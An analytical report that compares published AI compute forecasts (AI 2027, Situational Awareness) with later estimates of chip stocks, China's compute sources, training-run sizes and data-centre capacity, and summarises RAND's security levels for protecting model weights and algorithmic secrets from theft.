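Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it adds up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, for a total of about 280,000 H100e. Nearly nine-tenths of these were either in servers that employees of the manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted or apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false and raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

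At the Chinese end, it multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The first estimate changes eightfold from one end of that range to the other.

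Other published estimates are close but not independent. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, supplied the dealer method and an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

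Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 180,000 H100e. There is therefore good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but the total is uncertain by a factor of about five.

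### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100e in foreign data centres (90 per cent interval: 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than they had from any other single source. The estimate combines known projects, such as ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, with a multiplier for unreported clusters. The upper limit is far higher, since *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent.

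ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but one of its readers argues more convincingly that they can. Training needs fast links between the chips at a site, but the researchers who direct it can be on another continent. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models which suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell exports to China, but the patterns don't show whether the chips were smuggled or rented.

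Renting looked legal for years because the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, had advised that they did not cover computing capacity sold as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On 16 November 2026, the bureau issued a rule restricting such rentals. Suppliers now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Dean rates an H100 at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their operator starts to provide such access. The bureau also maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal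 since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the $20,000 per H100e that Dean expected for 2026, that much money would buy 2.2 to 3.1 million H100e. Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres would probably soon grow well beyond ChinaTalk's estimate.

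### Chinese-made chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-designed chips totaled 904,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with an interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of that total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute after the H20 ban, at least by rated speed, though real performance may be lower.

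Many of these chips were designed in China but made elsewhere. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million processor dies for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of the controls. RAND estimates that these dies are equivalent to about 1 million H100s. Huawei's 910B chip contains one such die and its 910C contains two, so the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million dies. TSMC could have supplied all of them, so the count is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce.

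Estimates of that capacity differ. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the output of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes a plan to increase output fivefold within two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It adds that SMIC gets substantially fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC. SemiAnalysis nevertheless calculates that all of SMIC's advanced capacity could yield tens of millions of Huawei dies a year, so processors are probably not the main limit.

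High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reports that the United States tightened controls on HBM in December 2024 and that no Chinese company was making it in volume as of November 2026. Huawei says its latest chips use HBM of its own design but has not said who makes it. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Chinese companies buy foreign HBM on the grey market and that prices of Chinese AI chips rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months. Even the older 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000.

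Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its new 950PR chips in 2026. If each provides as much compute as a 910C, or 0.77 H100e, they would add about 580,000 H100e, roughly 2 per cent of the 25 million that Dean projected for the world that year. The Institute for Progress similarly estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026, which leaves China with 2 to 5 per cent of the two countries' total. China therefore cannot keep a 12 per cent share without large numbers of foreign chips.

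Dean's three-year lag for China looks about right, or slightly too short. Huawei's 910C falls short of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and RAND puts the lag at about four years. Huawei plans to catch up by stacking layers of circuits. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first such chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

### What the sources add up to

The medians and 90 per cent intervals below are ChinaTalk's, for the end of 2025.

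| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's companion article also arrives at 2.8 million H100e, by estimating how much compute China's AI workloads require. The two writers worked separately, but the companion article's writer calls his method the less precise of the two, so the close match is partly luck. The chips inside China come to 1.8 million H100e. A government speech that a reader sent to ChinaTalk put China's AI compute at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second, which equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations.

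China's share of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide is then 14 per cent with rented chips and 9 per cent without them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* similarly puts China's share of the compute delivered since 2022 at about 10 per cent, against 72 per cent for the United States. Another Epoch AI dataset puts China at about 5 per cent, probably because it leaves out smuggled chips. Dean's 14 per cent is a share of use and includes chips abroad, so the right comparison is ChinaTalk's 14 per cent, which includes rented chips. His assumption held up well to the end of 2025, although ChinaTalk's interval runs from 9 to 24 per cent.

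### No sign yet of a central project

In AI 2027, a joint project led by DeepCent uses almost half of China's AI compute by mid-2026. The evidence from late 2026 shows no such project, though most of it is indirect. Chinese companies still order chips separately. In May, the United States approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, and several rival firms order from Huawei. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* earlier described the domestic supply as fragmented across developers. State planning has also produced many sites. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, counts 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres in 2023, a year into the government's "East Data, West Compute" programme.

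A site like the story's zone at Tianwan, with 2 million H100e, would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e and draws 170 megawatts, and projects 141,000 H100e by early 2028. At the same efficiency, 2 million H100e would draw more than 4 gigawatts. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on satellite images, and a site with 25 times the capacity would probably attract attention, even if smuggled Nvidia chips reduced its power needs.

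Beijing influences what companies buy, as its guidance on the H200 shows. Huawei's engineers also reportedly worked with the developer DeepSeek before it released its V4 model in April 2026, but neither example amounts to pooling chips. If Chinese companies still use 20 to 40 per cent of their compute for advanced AI, they would together have 0.6 to 1.1 million H100e for it, based on ChinaTalk's total. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

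### Europe 2031

Another scenario, Europe 2031, adapts the AI 2027 model to estimate how much compute Europe will have. Its *Compute Forecast* measures capacity in gigawatts and starts from an AI Futures Project estimate of 435 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. It then projects that annual growth in AI compute will slow from a factor of 2.2 to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. The result is 373 gigawatts in 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. As a check, the forecast estimates that half of all EUV capacity, if used for AI, could produce chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts over the period.

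Dean counts Europe as part of his "rest of the world". Europe 2031 builds its European figure from a list of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. Their combined capacity reaches about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 in 2031, with 37 per cent of the 2031 total in France. Europe's share of computing power rises from 5 per cent today to 8 per cent in 2028, then falls back to just over 5. In the story's epilogue, Europe adopts a much more ambitious policy and triples its share.

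| Region | Default share, 2031 | Epilogue share, 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | about 60% |
| China | 15% | about 13.5% |
| Europe | just over 5% | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 11% | slightly below 11% |

The forecast for 2031 is consistent with the list, since 21 gigawatts is 5.6 per cent of 373. The near-term figures fit less well. If world capacity doubles in 2026, Europe's 2 gigawatts at the end of the year would be about 3 per cent. The authors warn that companies may never build some announced sites and that their list may omit others. The estimate for the rest of the world is even less well supported. Its share of 11 per cent would be about 41 gigawatts, but the large projects the authors name total less than 24.

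Measuring in gigawatts makes China's share of computing power look larger, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. China's current share is estimated at 11.5 per cent in gigawatts but about 5 per cent in H100e. If this efficiency gap persists, 15 per cent of the world's gigawatts in 2031 would be about 7 per cent of its H100e. The projection uses gigawatts because policymakers plan electricity grids in them, and because Europe and the United States run the same hardware.

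### How one decision can outweigh a year of trend

China's share of computing power changes slowly in projections based on trends. It moves by one percentage point over three years in Dean's projection and by about four points over five years in Europe 2031's. Policy can change it faster. If the United States had approved all 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to China, and China had accepted them, they would have made up 8.5 per cent of the 40 million H100e that Dean projected for the end of 2026. The chips that officials approved would have made up about 2 per cent, and the H200s that Nvidia appears to have sold in the quarter to October would make up about 0.2 per cent.

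The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The November rule could reduce the compute available to Chinese companies. If it ended all renting and they found no substitute, the 14 per cent share at the end of 2025 would fall to 9 per cent.

A forecaster also has to predict what both the US and Chinese governments will do. The US government allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026, but the Chinese government held back most of the chips. Enforcement matters as much as the rules do, since the dies that TSMC made for Huawei's proxy were equivalent to about 12 per cent of Dean's figure for the world stock at the end of 2024.

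These decisions mostly change which countries get the chips, because factories already sell nearly everything they can make. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the November rule would not reduce its total revenue, since other customers were waiting for the same chips. A forecast can therefore be accurate about the world's total compute but badly wrong about how it is divided between countries.

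## How have the compute projections held up?

AI 2027's forecasts can now be compared with fairly firm outside estimates for the end of 2025, and with partial data and companies' plans for 2026. Most of the estimates below are Epoch AI's. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's February 2026 review of its own forecasts, provides the revenue comparison for 2025. Quartz (2026) gives the capital spending of the four largest cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft). The forecasts of revenue, and of power at the end of 2025, are from the story itself. The others are Dean's or follow from his figures.

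| Quantity | Date | Forecast | Later estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | End of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| World stock | End of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 50 million sold, if growth stays at 2.5 times a year | Calculated from Epoch AI's October 2026 rate |
| Leading company's fleet | End of 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million (OpenAI) | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
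| Leading company's fleet | Average for 2026 | 4 million H100e | About 3.8 million, if OpenAI's fleet quadruples | Calculated from Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Leading company's power | End of 2025 | 2 GW | 1.9 GW (OpenAI) | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Leading company's power | End of 2026 | About 4 GW | 5 to 6 GW (outside forecasts) | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | End of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | AI Futures Project, February 2026 |
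| Leading company's annualised revenue | End of 2026 | $55 billion | Nearly $45 billion by May (Anthropic) | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| AI data-centre spending | 2025 | $400 billion | $413 billion (four companies, all purposes) | Quartz, May 2026 |
| AI data-centre spending | 2026 | $600 billion | $600 to $700 billion (same four, projected) | Quartz, May 2026 |
| Largest training run | February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known, Grok 4) | Epoch AI, mid-2026 |

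The industry is close to the forecast or ahead of it in every row except the last, where the largest known training run is an eighth of the predicted size.

### The world stock and the leading company's fleet

Dean's figure for the end of 2025 was only 10 per cent below the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by then, because two errors largely cancelled. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million at the end of 2024. Dean's estimate for that date was 8.5 million, though part of the difference may be older chips, since Epoch AI's series starts in 2022. He also expected the stock to grow only 2.1 times in 2025. If he had applied that growth rate to 6.7 million, he would have predicted 14 million and missed by 30 per cent.

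The result also depended on the date of the check. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e, which made the forecast look too high. Epoch AI's later figures were 16 million for the end of September 2025 and 20 million for the end of December, which made the same forecast look slightly too low.

Dean's forecast of 40 million H100e for 2026 requires chipmakers to sell about 20 million during the year, one and a half times what they sold in 2025. At Epoch AI's latest growth rate, the stock would reach about 50 million by the end of the year. Even if chips take three months to install, about 40 million of those would be running by then, so the forecast is more likely to be too low than too high.

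Dean's figure of 15 gigawatts for the world's AI power demand in 2025 also looks reasonable. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the chips in the January count needed over 10 gigawatts. At the same ratio, 20 million H100e would need at least 13 gigawatts.

The pattern for the leading company is similar. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, by Epoch AI's median estimates. Dean started too high, at 460,000, but expected slower growth. He projected that the leading company would hold 9 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025, or 1.6 million H100e, which is well within Epoch AI's interval. The story is further off, with OpenBrain at 2.5 million H100e on 2 gigawatts in late 2025. OpenAI had almost as much power but 30 per cent less compute.

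OpenAI has not yet published a power figure for 2026. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. With more efficient chips, that would mean another fourfold increase in compute. OpenAI would end the year with about 7 million H100e and average 3.8 million over the year. That average is very close to Dean's 4 million, but both figures are forecasts, so this match is weaker evidence than the one for 2025.

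### Revenue and spending

OpenAI's annualised revenue exceeded AI 2027's figure for 2025 by about a tenth. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than that of OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company. AI 2027 forecasts annualised revenue of $55 billion for the end of 2026. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, up from $9 billion at the start of the year. Unless its growth nearly stopped, it would pass the forecast well before December.

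Spending on compute has also kept up with the projections. OpenAI spent about $16 billion in 2025, which matches the higher of Dean's two figures. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, while Dean projected $30 billion in one place and $40 billion in another.

Industry-wide spending is harder to compare because the published totals measure different things. The four companies' $413 billion for 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, includes investment unrelated to AI and leaves out smaller cloud companies and all of China. S&P Global (2026) counts suppliers' sales of AI infrastructure, which total $337 billion. Dean's forecast is also ambiguous, because he publishes $400 billion but his output of 11 million H100e at $25,000 each comes to only $275 billion. Spending in 2025 either roughly matched his forecast or exceeded it, depending on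 which figures are compared.

AI capital spending is probably running ahead of Dean's projection in 2026. Epoch AI expected the total to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion, a level Dean projects only for 2027. S&P Global is more conservative and expects the market it measures to reach $1.2 trillion in 2030. Further growth will depend more on borrowing. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

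### The largest training run

Dean expected a training run of 10^27 FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10^27 by February 2026. When AI Futures Project graded these forecasts, its best guess was that no leading company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It stressed that the uncertainty was extremely wide. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 fits this guess. That is half the compute of the story's Agent-0 and an eighth of Agent-1's.

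The forecast was reasonable when Dean made it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, using about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute had grown from there by 4.6 times a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in May 2025, it would have reached 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP in February 2026, almost exactly Agent-1's training compute. But the largest known run grew only 25-fold in the just under three years between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or about threefold a year. Epoch AI's faster rate covers a period that began in 2020, so it includes the jump to GPT-4.

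If the largest training runs grow by a factor of four to six each year from Grok 4, one of Agent-1's size would come between September 2026 and January 2027, seven to eleven months later than projected. No public estimate for a 2026 model yet shows whether a company has completed a run that large.

### Why the runs were smaller than the fleets allowed

OpenAI had enough chips for a much larger run. If its fleet grew at a steady rate through 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100e. At 30 per cent utilisation, the year's total is:

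900,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.3 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP

Agent-1 would have taken nearly half of this compute, and a model like Grok 4 about 6 per cent. Dean assumed that training runs would get 40 per cent. The error therefore lies almost entirely in how he divided the compute, a split he had called a best guess.

The best-supported explanation is that developers use most of their research compute for experiments and unreleased models. In 2024, the final training runs for OpenAI's released models took about 7 per cent of its compute spending. The same share of its 2025 compute would be 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which agrees with the size of Grok 4's training run. This agreement is independent evidence because the 7 per cent comes from reports of spending, not from an estimate of any 2025 model. The comparison is still rough, since Grok 4 is another company's model and shares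 of spending can differ from shares of FLOP.

Serving customers explains less. Dean expected it to use 30 per cent of the leading company's compute in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute this way. That would leave 50 per cent for everything else instead of 70. If training had shrunk in proportion, Agent-1 would still have received 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP.

Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what counts as one training run. AI Futures Project thinks OpenAI probably made GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by further training a single base model in different ways, although OpenAI has not confirmed this. A company that keeps training one base model may use a lot of compute without ever doing a single enormous run. Dean treats Agent-2's year of nearly continuous training as one run. Counting OpenAI's successive rounds of training the same way would give a larger total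 than any single round, which would narrow the gap with the forecast. Reinforcement learning also reduces the total because its utilisation is lower. At 20 per cent utilisation instead of 30, the same chips perform a third fewer operations.

Developers may also have preferred smaller models. This overlaps with the previous explanation, since a company that reuses a base model also keeps that model's size. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so at least one developer chose a smaller run while its fleet was growing quickly. Outsiders can get some evidence of a model's size from its speed and price, because larger models tend to be slower and more expensive to run. They can't do this for a large model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

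A company could have trained a bigger model without announcing it, but the size of its data centres limits how big. In Epoch AI's list of sites, the largest one OpenAI used in late 2025 was Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, with 370,000 H100e from October. Four months on all of those chips would yield 1.2 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, two to three times Grok 4's total. OpenAI also had about 250,000 H100e in Abilene by the end of December and shared another 210,000 with Microsoft at Goodyear. If it had linked all three sites and used them for nothing else, it might have reached 3 × 10^27 FLOP by February. The list is incomplete, so a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP is still possible, but it would have needed most of the company's large sites at once. A hidden run two or three times the size of Grok 4's is much more plausible.

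Company accounts would provide the clearest evidence. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on final training runs before they went public, and a similar disclosure from OpenAI or Anthropic would show whether these runs still take as small a share as they did in 2024. If OpenAI's fleet averages 3.8 million H100e in 2026, a training run that used 7 per cent of the year's compute would take 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A reliable estimate well above that for a 2026 model would mean OpenAI had moved compute back into large runs, while one below 10^27 would suggest it had stopped scaling them up.

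### The cluster table in "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an older projection in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* estimates the size of the largest training cluster for every second year. He starts from the roughly 10,000 H100e that trained GPT-4 and increases the number tenfold every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. He assumes 1 kilowatt of power per H100e.

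The table compares his figures with Epoch AI's records. The 2026 power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which it updated in November.

| Year | Projected cluster | Projected power | Largest single site (H100e) | Largest single site (power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 0.1 GW | 100,000 (Colossus 1, September) | About 0.14 GW |
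| 2026 | 1 million H100e | 1 GW | 1.1 million (Colossus 2, projected for July) | 1.04 GW (New Carlisle), 0.95 GW (Colossus 2) |
| 2028 | 10 million H100e | 10 GW | 3.7 million (Meta Hyperion, planned for January) | 2.3 GW (Fairwater Wisconsin, planned) |
| 2030 | 100 million H100e | 100 GW | No data yet | No data yet |

The 2024 power figure is based on the assumption that SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 drew as much power per chip then as it did later, when it had about 200,000 H100e and Epoch AI recorded 280 megawatts. Epoch AI's 2026 figure for Colossus 2 was a projection, but later evidence supports it. In November, Epoch AI put Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. The Huawei site has about 81,000 H100e, so Colossus 2 must have nearly 1.2 million.

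Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026 are therefore very close, two years after he made them. Epoch AI warns that about one in five of its power estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4, but an error of that size would be small compared with the tenfold steps in his table. He also projected faster growth than the longer trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. At that pace, the record would have grown from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to only about 540,000 in July 2026. Instead, it doubled every seven months, growing by a factor of 3.3 per year.

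The projections for 2028 look harder to meet. In *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, Cottier (2026) expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and a return to the trend around the end of that year. Hyperion's planned 3.7 million H100e in January 2028 would be about 70 per cent of what Aschenbrenner's growth rate gives for that month. Aschenbrenner's figure for August 2028 is 10 million, and no site on Epoch AI's list comes near it. The list includes only projects already under construction. Companies can now build a large site in under two years, so one of that size could still be finished by then, but construction would have to begin almost at once.

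Aschenbrenner projected a 10-gigawatt cluster for 2028, but that much capacity may instead be spread over several data centres. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts across all its data centres in 2027. Aschenbrenner thought power would be the main obstacle to larger clusters, and companies can partly avoid that obstacle by placing their chips in several regions.

Dean was projecting training clusters, but a large data centre can run many jobs at once, as Epoch AI notes. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. No known training run has used a million H100e. Four months on all of Colossus 2 would yield 3.5 to 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to train Agent-1, so by November 2026 a single site could have hosted the run that Dean expected by February.

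Aschenbrenner's simpler method predicted the size of training runs better than Dean's. Situational Awareness projects that training compute will grow by a factor of 3.2 a year, the same rate as the clusters. Starting from GPT-4, that gives about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, close to Grok 4's training compute, and 1.1 × 10^27 in February 2026. One match may be luck, but his method doesn't require a forecaster to know how a company divides its compute.

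His projections for the whole industry have also held up. For 2026, he expected about $500 billion of AI investment and shipments in the tens of millions of H100e. He expected yearly investment to exceed $1 trillion by 2027. The four largest cloud companies alone plan to spend more than $500 billion in 2026. If the stock grows from 20 to 50 million H100e this year, shipments will be about 30 million.

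### How a correct compute forecast can go with a wrong forecast of models

Dean's prediction of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was within 10 per cent, but his prediction of the largest known run was off by a factor of eight. Knowing the exact fleet would not have helped him, because a company can give a single run anything from a few per cent of its compute to nearly half. Forecasters also have to estimate how capable a model a given amount of compute will produce. Most of the scenario team's uncertainty is about this, so the scenario's grading gives less weight to its compute predictions, which make up seven of its 15 numerical predictions for 2025.

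Some later forecasts can still be right when the projected size of a training run is wrong. Despite the smaller runs, the authors judged progress on long coding tasks to be on pace with one version of their 2025 model. Better training methods and more reinforcement learning can partly replace a larger run, and the experiments that find those methods use the same fleet. Forecasts that depend on the whole fleet, such as how much compute is available for experiments or for serving customers, can therefore be right even if the forecast for the largest model is wrong.

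There might even be more AI copies than Dean projected. By his square-root rule, a model trained with an eighth of the compute has about a third of the parameters, so the same chips can run more copies. We can't tell from the chip count whether those copies could do the research in the story.

AI 2027 also got the gap between companies wrong, even though the fleet forecast was correct. The scenario puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, while AI Futures Project now estimates a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies. Dean had expected the two or three largest developers to have similar amounts of compute, so the close race fits his forecast better than the scenario's plot does.

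Smaller training runs also mean that stolen weights would save a rival little training time. With 2 million H100e at 30 per cent utilisation, the story's Chinese zone would need 11 weeks to train Agent-1 but only ten days to train a model the size of Grok 4. Most of the stolen weights' value would then lie in the experiments behind the model, which at OpenAI in 2024 cost several times as much as the final runs.

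## How is the protection of AI models against theft projected?

In AI 2027, China gets its best model by stealing it, so the scenario needs a forecast of how well developers can protect their systems. Dean starts from RAND's (2024) scale for the security of model weights. RAND defines each of the five levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a developer at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | People | Time | Budget |
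|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Intelligence agencies, in a standard operation | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
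| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

State attackers also have legal cover, can intercept communications and can use infrastructure built over decades. The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations each year, but only a handful of SL5-type operations. RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment. A developer at SL2 may therefore have little protection against its own staff.

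RAND decided what each level requires by listing 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and asking experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. A security measure belongs to the lowest level at which attackers could use the method it blocks. At SL2, a developer keeps weights on servers and off laptops. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the developer is running the model for users. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

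The lower levels have firmer support than the higher ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. One reason for doubt is that states may have methods nobody else knows about. In 1985, a researcher published a way to read information from the electromagnetic radiation from computers. According to *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by RAND report co-authors Lahav and Nevo, many states had been using the technique since the Second World War.

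### How Dean made the levels measurable

Dean turns RAND's scale into two, one for weights and one for algorithmic secrets. A developer reaches weights level 3, for example, if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping a level-3 attacker from stealing its best model's weights in under two months. The 95 per cent applies to a single attempt, so if ten independent attackers of that class each have a 5 per cent chance of success, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

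The time limit lets Dean express a theft as a rate of data transfer. He expects the best model of April 2027 to take up 10 terabytes:

10 TB ÷ 2 months = 5 TB per month ≈ 15 megabits per second

Many home broadband connections are faster than that. The traffic would also be easy to miss among a large developer's normal output. Dean estimates that OpenAI's customer traffic in 2024 was about 2 trillion tokens a day. That is roughly 8 terabytes of text, and the theft would add only 2 per cent to it. His published rates only partly follow the two-month rule. For December 2026 he gives an 8-terabyte model and a rate of 2.5 terabytes a month, so the theft would take more than three months.

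The scale for secrets has no such time limit. A developer reaches a given level if it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the past month's most important 10 kilobytes of information. A kilobyte of text is about 170 words.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A developer can store model weights in a few places and monitor what leaves them, but it cannot contain ideas this way. Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at the leading US company had broad access to its algorithmic secrets at the end of 2024, and that many could reproduce them from memory. A rival could obtain the secrets by hiring one of these people. He thought even a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to obtain an important insight.

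RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights supports this view in more detail. It draws on 20 experts and lists 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to ideas, such as looking over someone's shoulder or drawing out information in conversation. The experts were most worried about intelligence gathered from people, including through employees' careless talk. They judged several methods feasible even for amateurs because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. An idea's value has little to do with how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism central to today's language models, for example, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

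RAND's main defence for ideas is to divide them up so that few people know them all, because ideas take up too little data for bandwidth limits to protect them. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, and level 4 separates them with encryption so that no insider can get everything. At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, staff work only at approved secure sites, and some may have to live there. Dividing up ideas hampers AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

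RAND cites Dean's forecast as an example of a quantitative approach but takes a qualitative one itself. Dean's threshold of 1 kilobyte is precise, but no developer can rank a month of research by usefulness accurately enough to apply it. RAND lets each developer decide which ideas need protection, which is more practical for a security team but gives a forecaster nothing to measure. Neither approach puts the security of secrets ahead of the security of weights. RAND requires a suitable level of weight security before any extra measures for ideas, partly because stolen weights can reveal how a developer trained the model. In Dean's forecast, the security level for secrets never exceeds the level for weights.

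They also agree that stolen ideas are most useful to a strong rival. A thief can run a stolen model at once, but a stolen training method helps only someone who has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Such a rival can then apply the method to every later model it trains.

### The forecast for the leading US company

| Date | Weights level | Secrets level | Staff with access to key secrets | Staff leaking to China |
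|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
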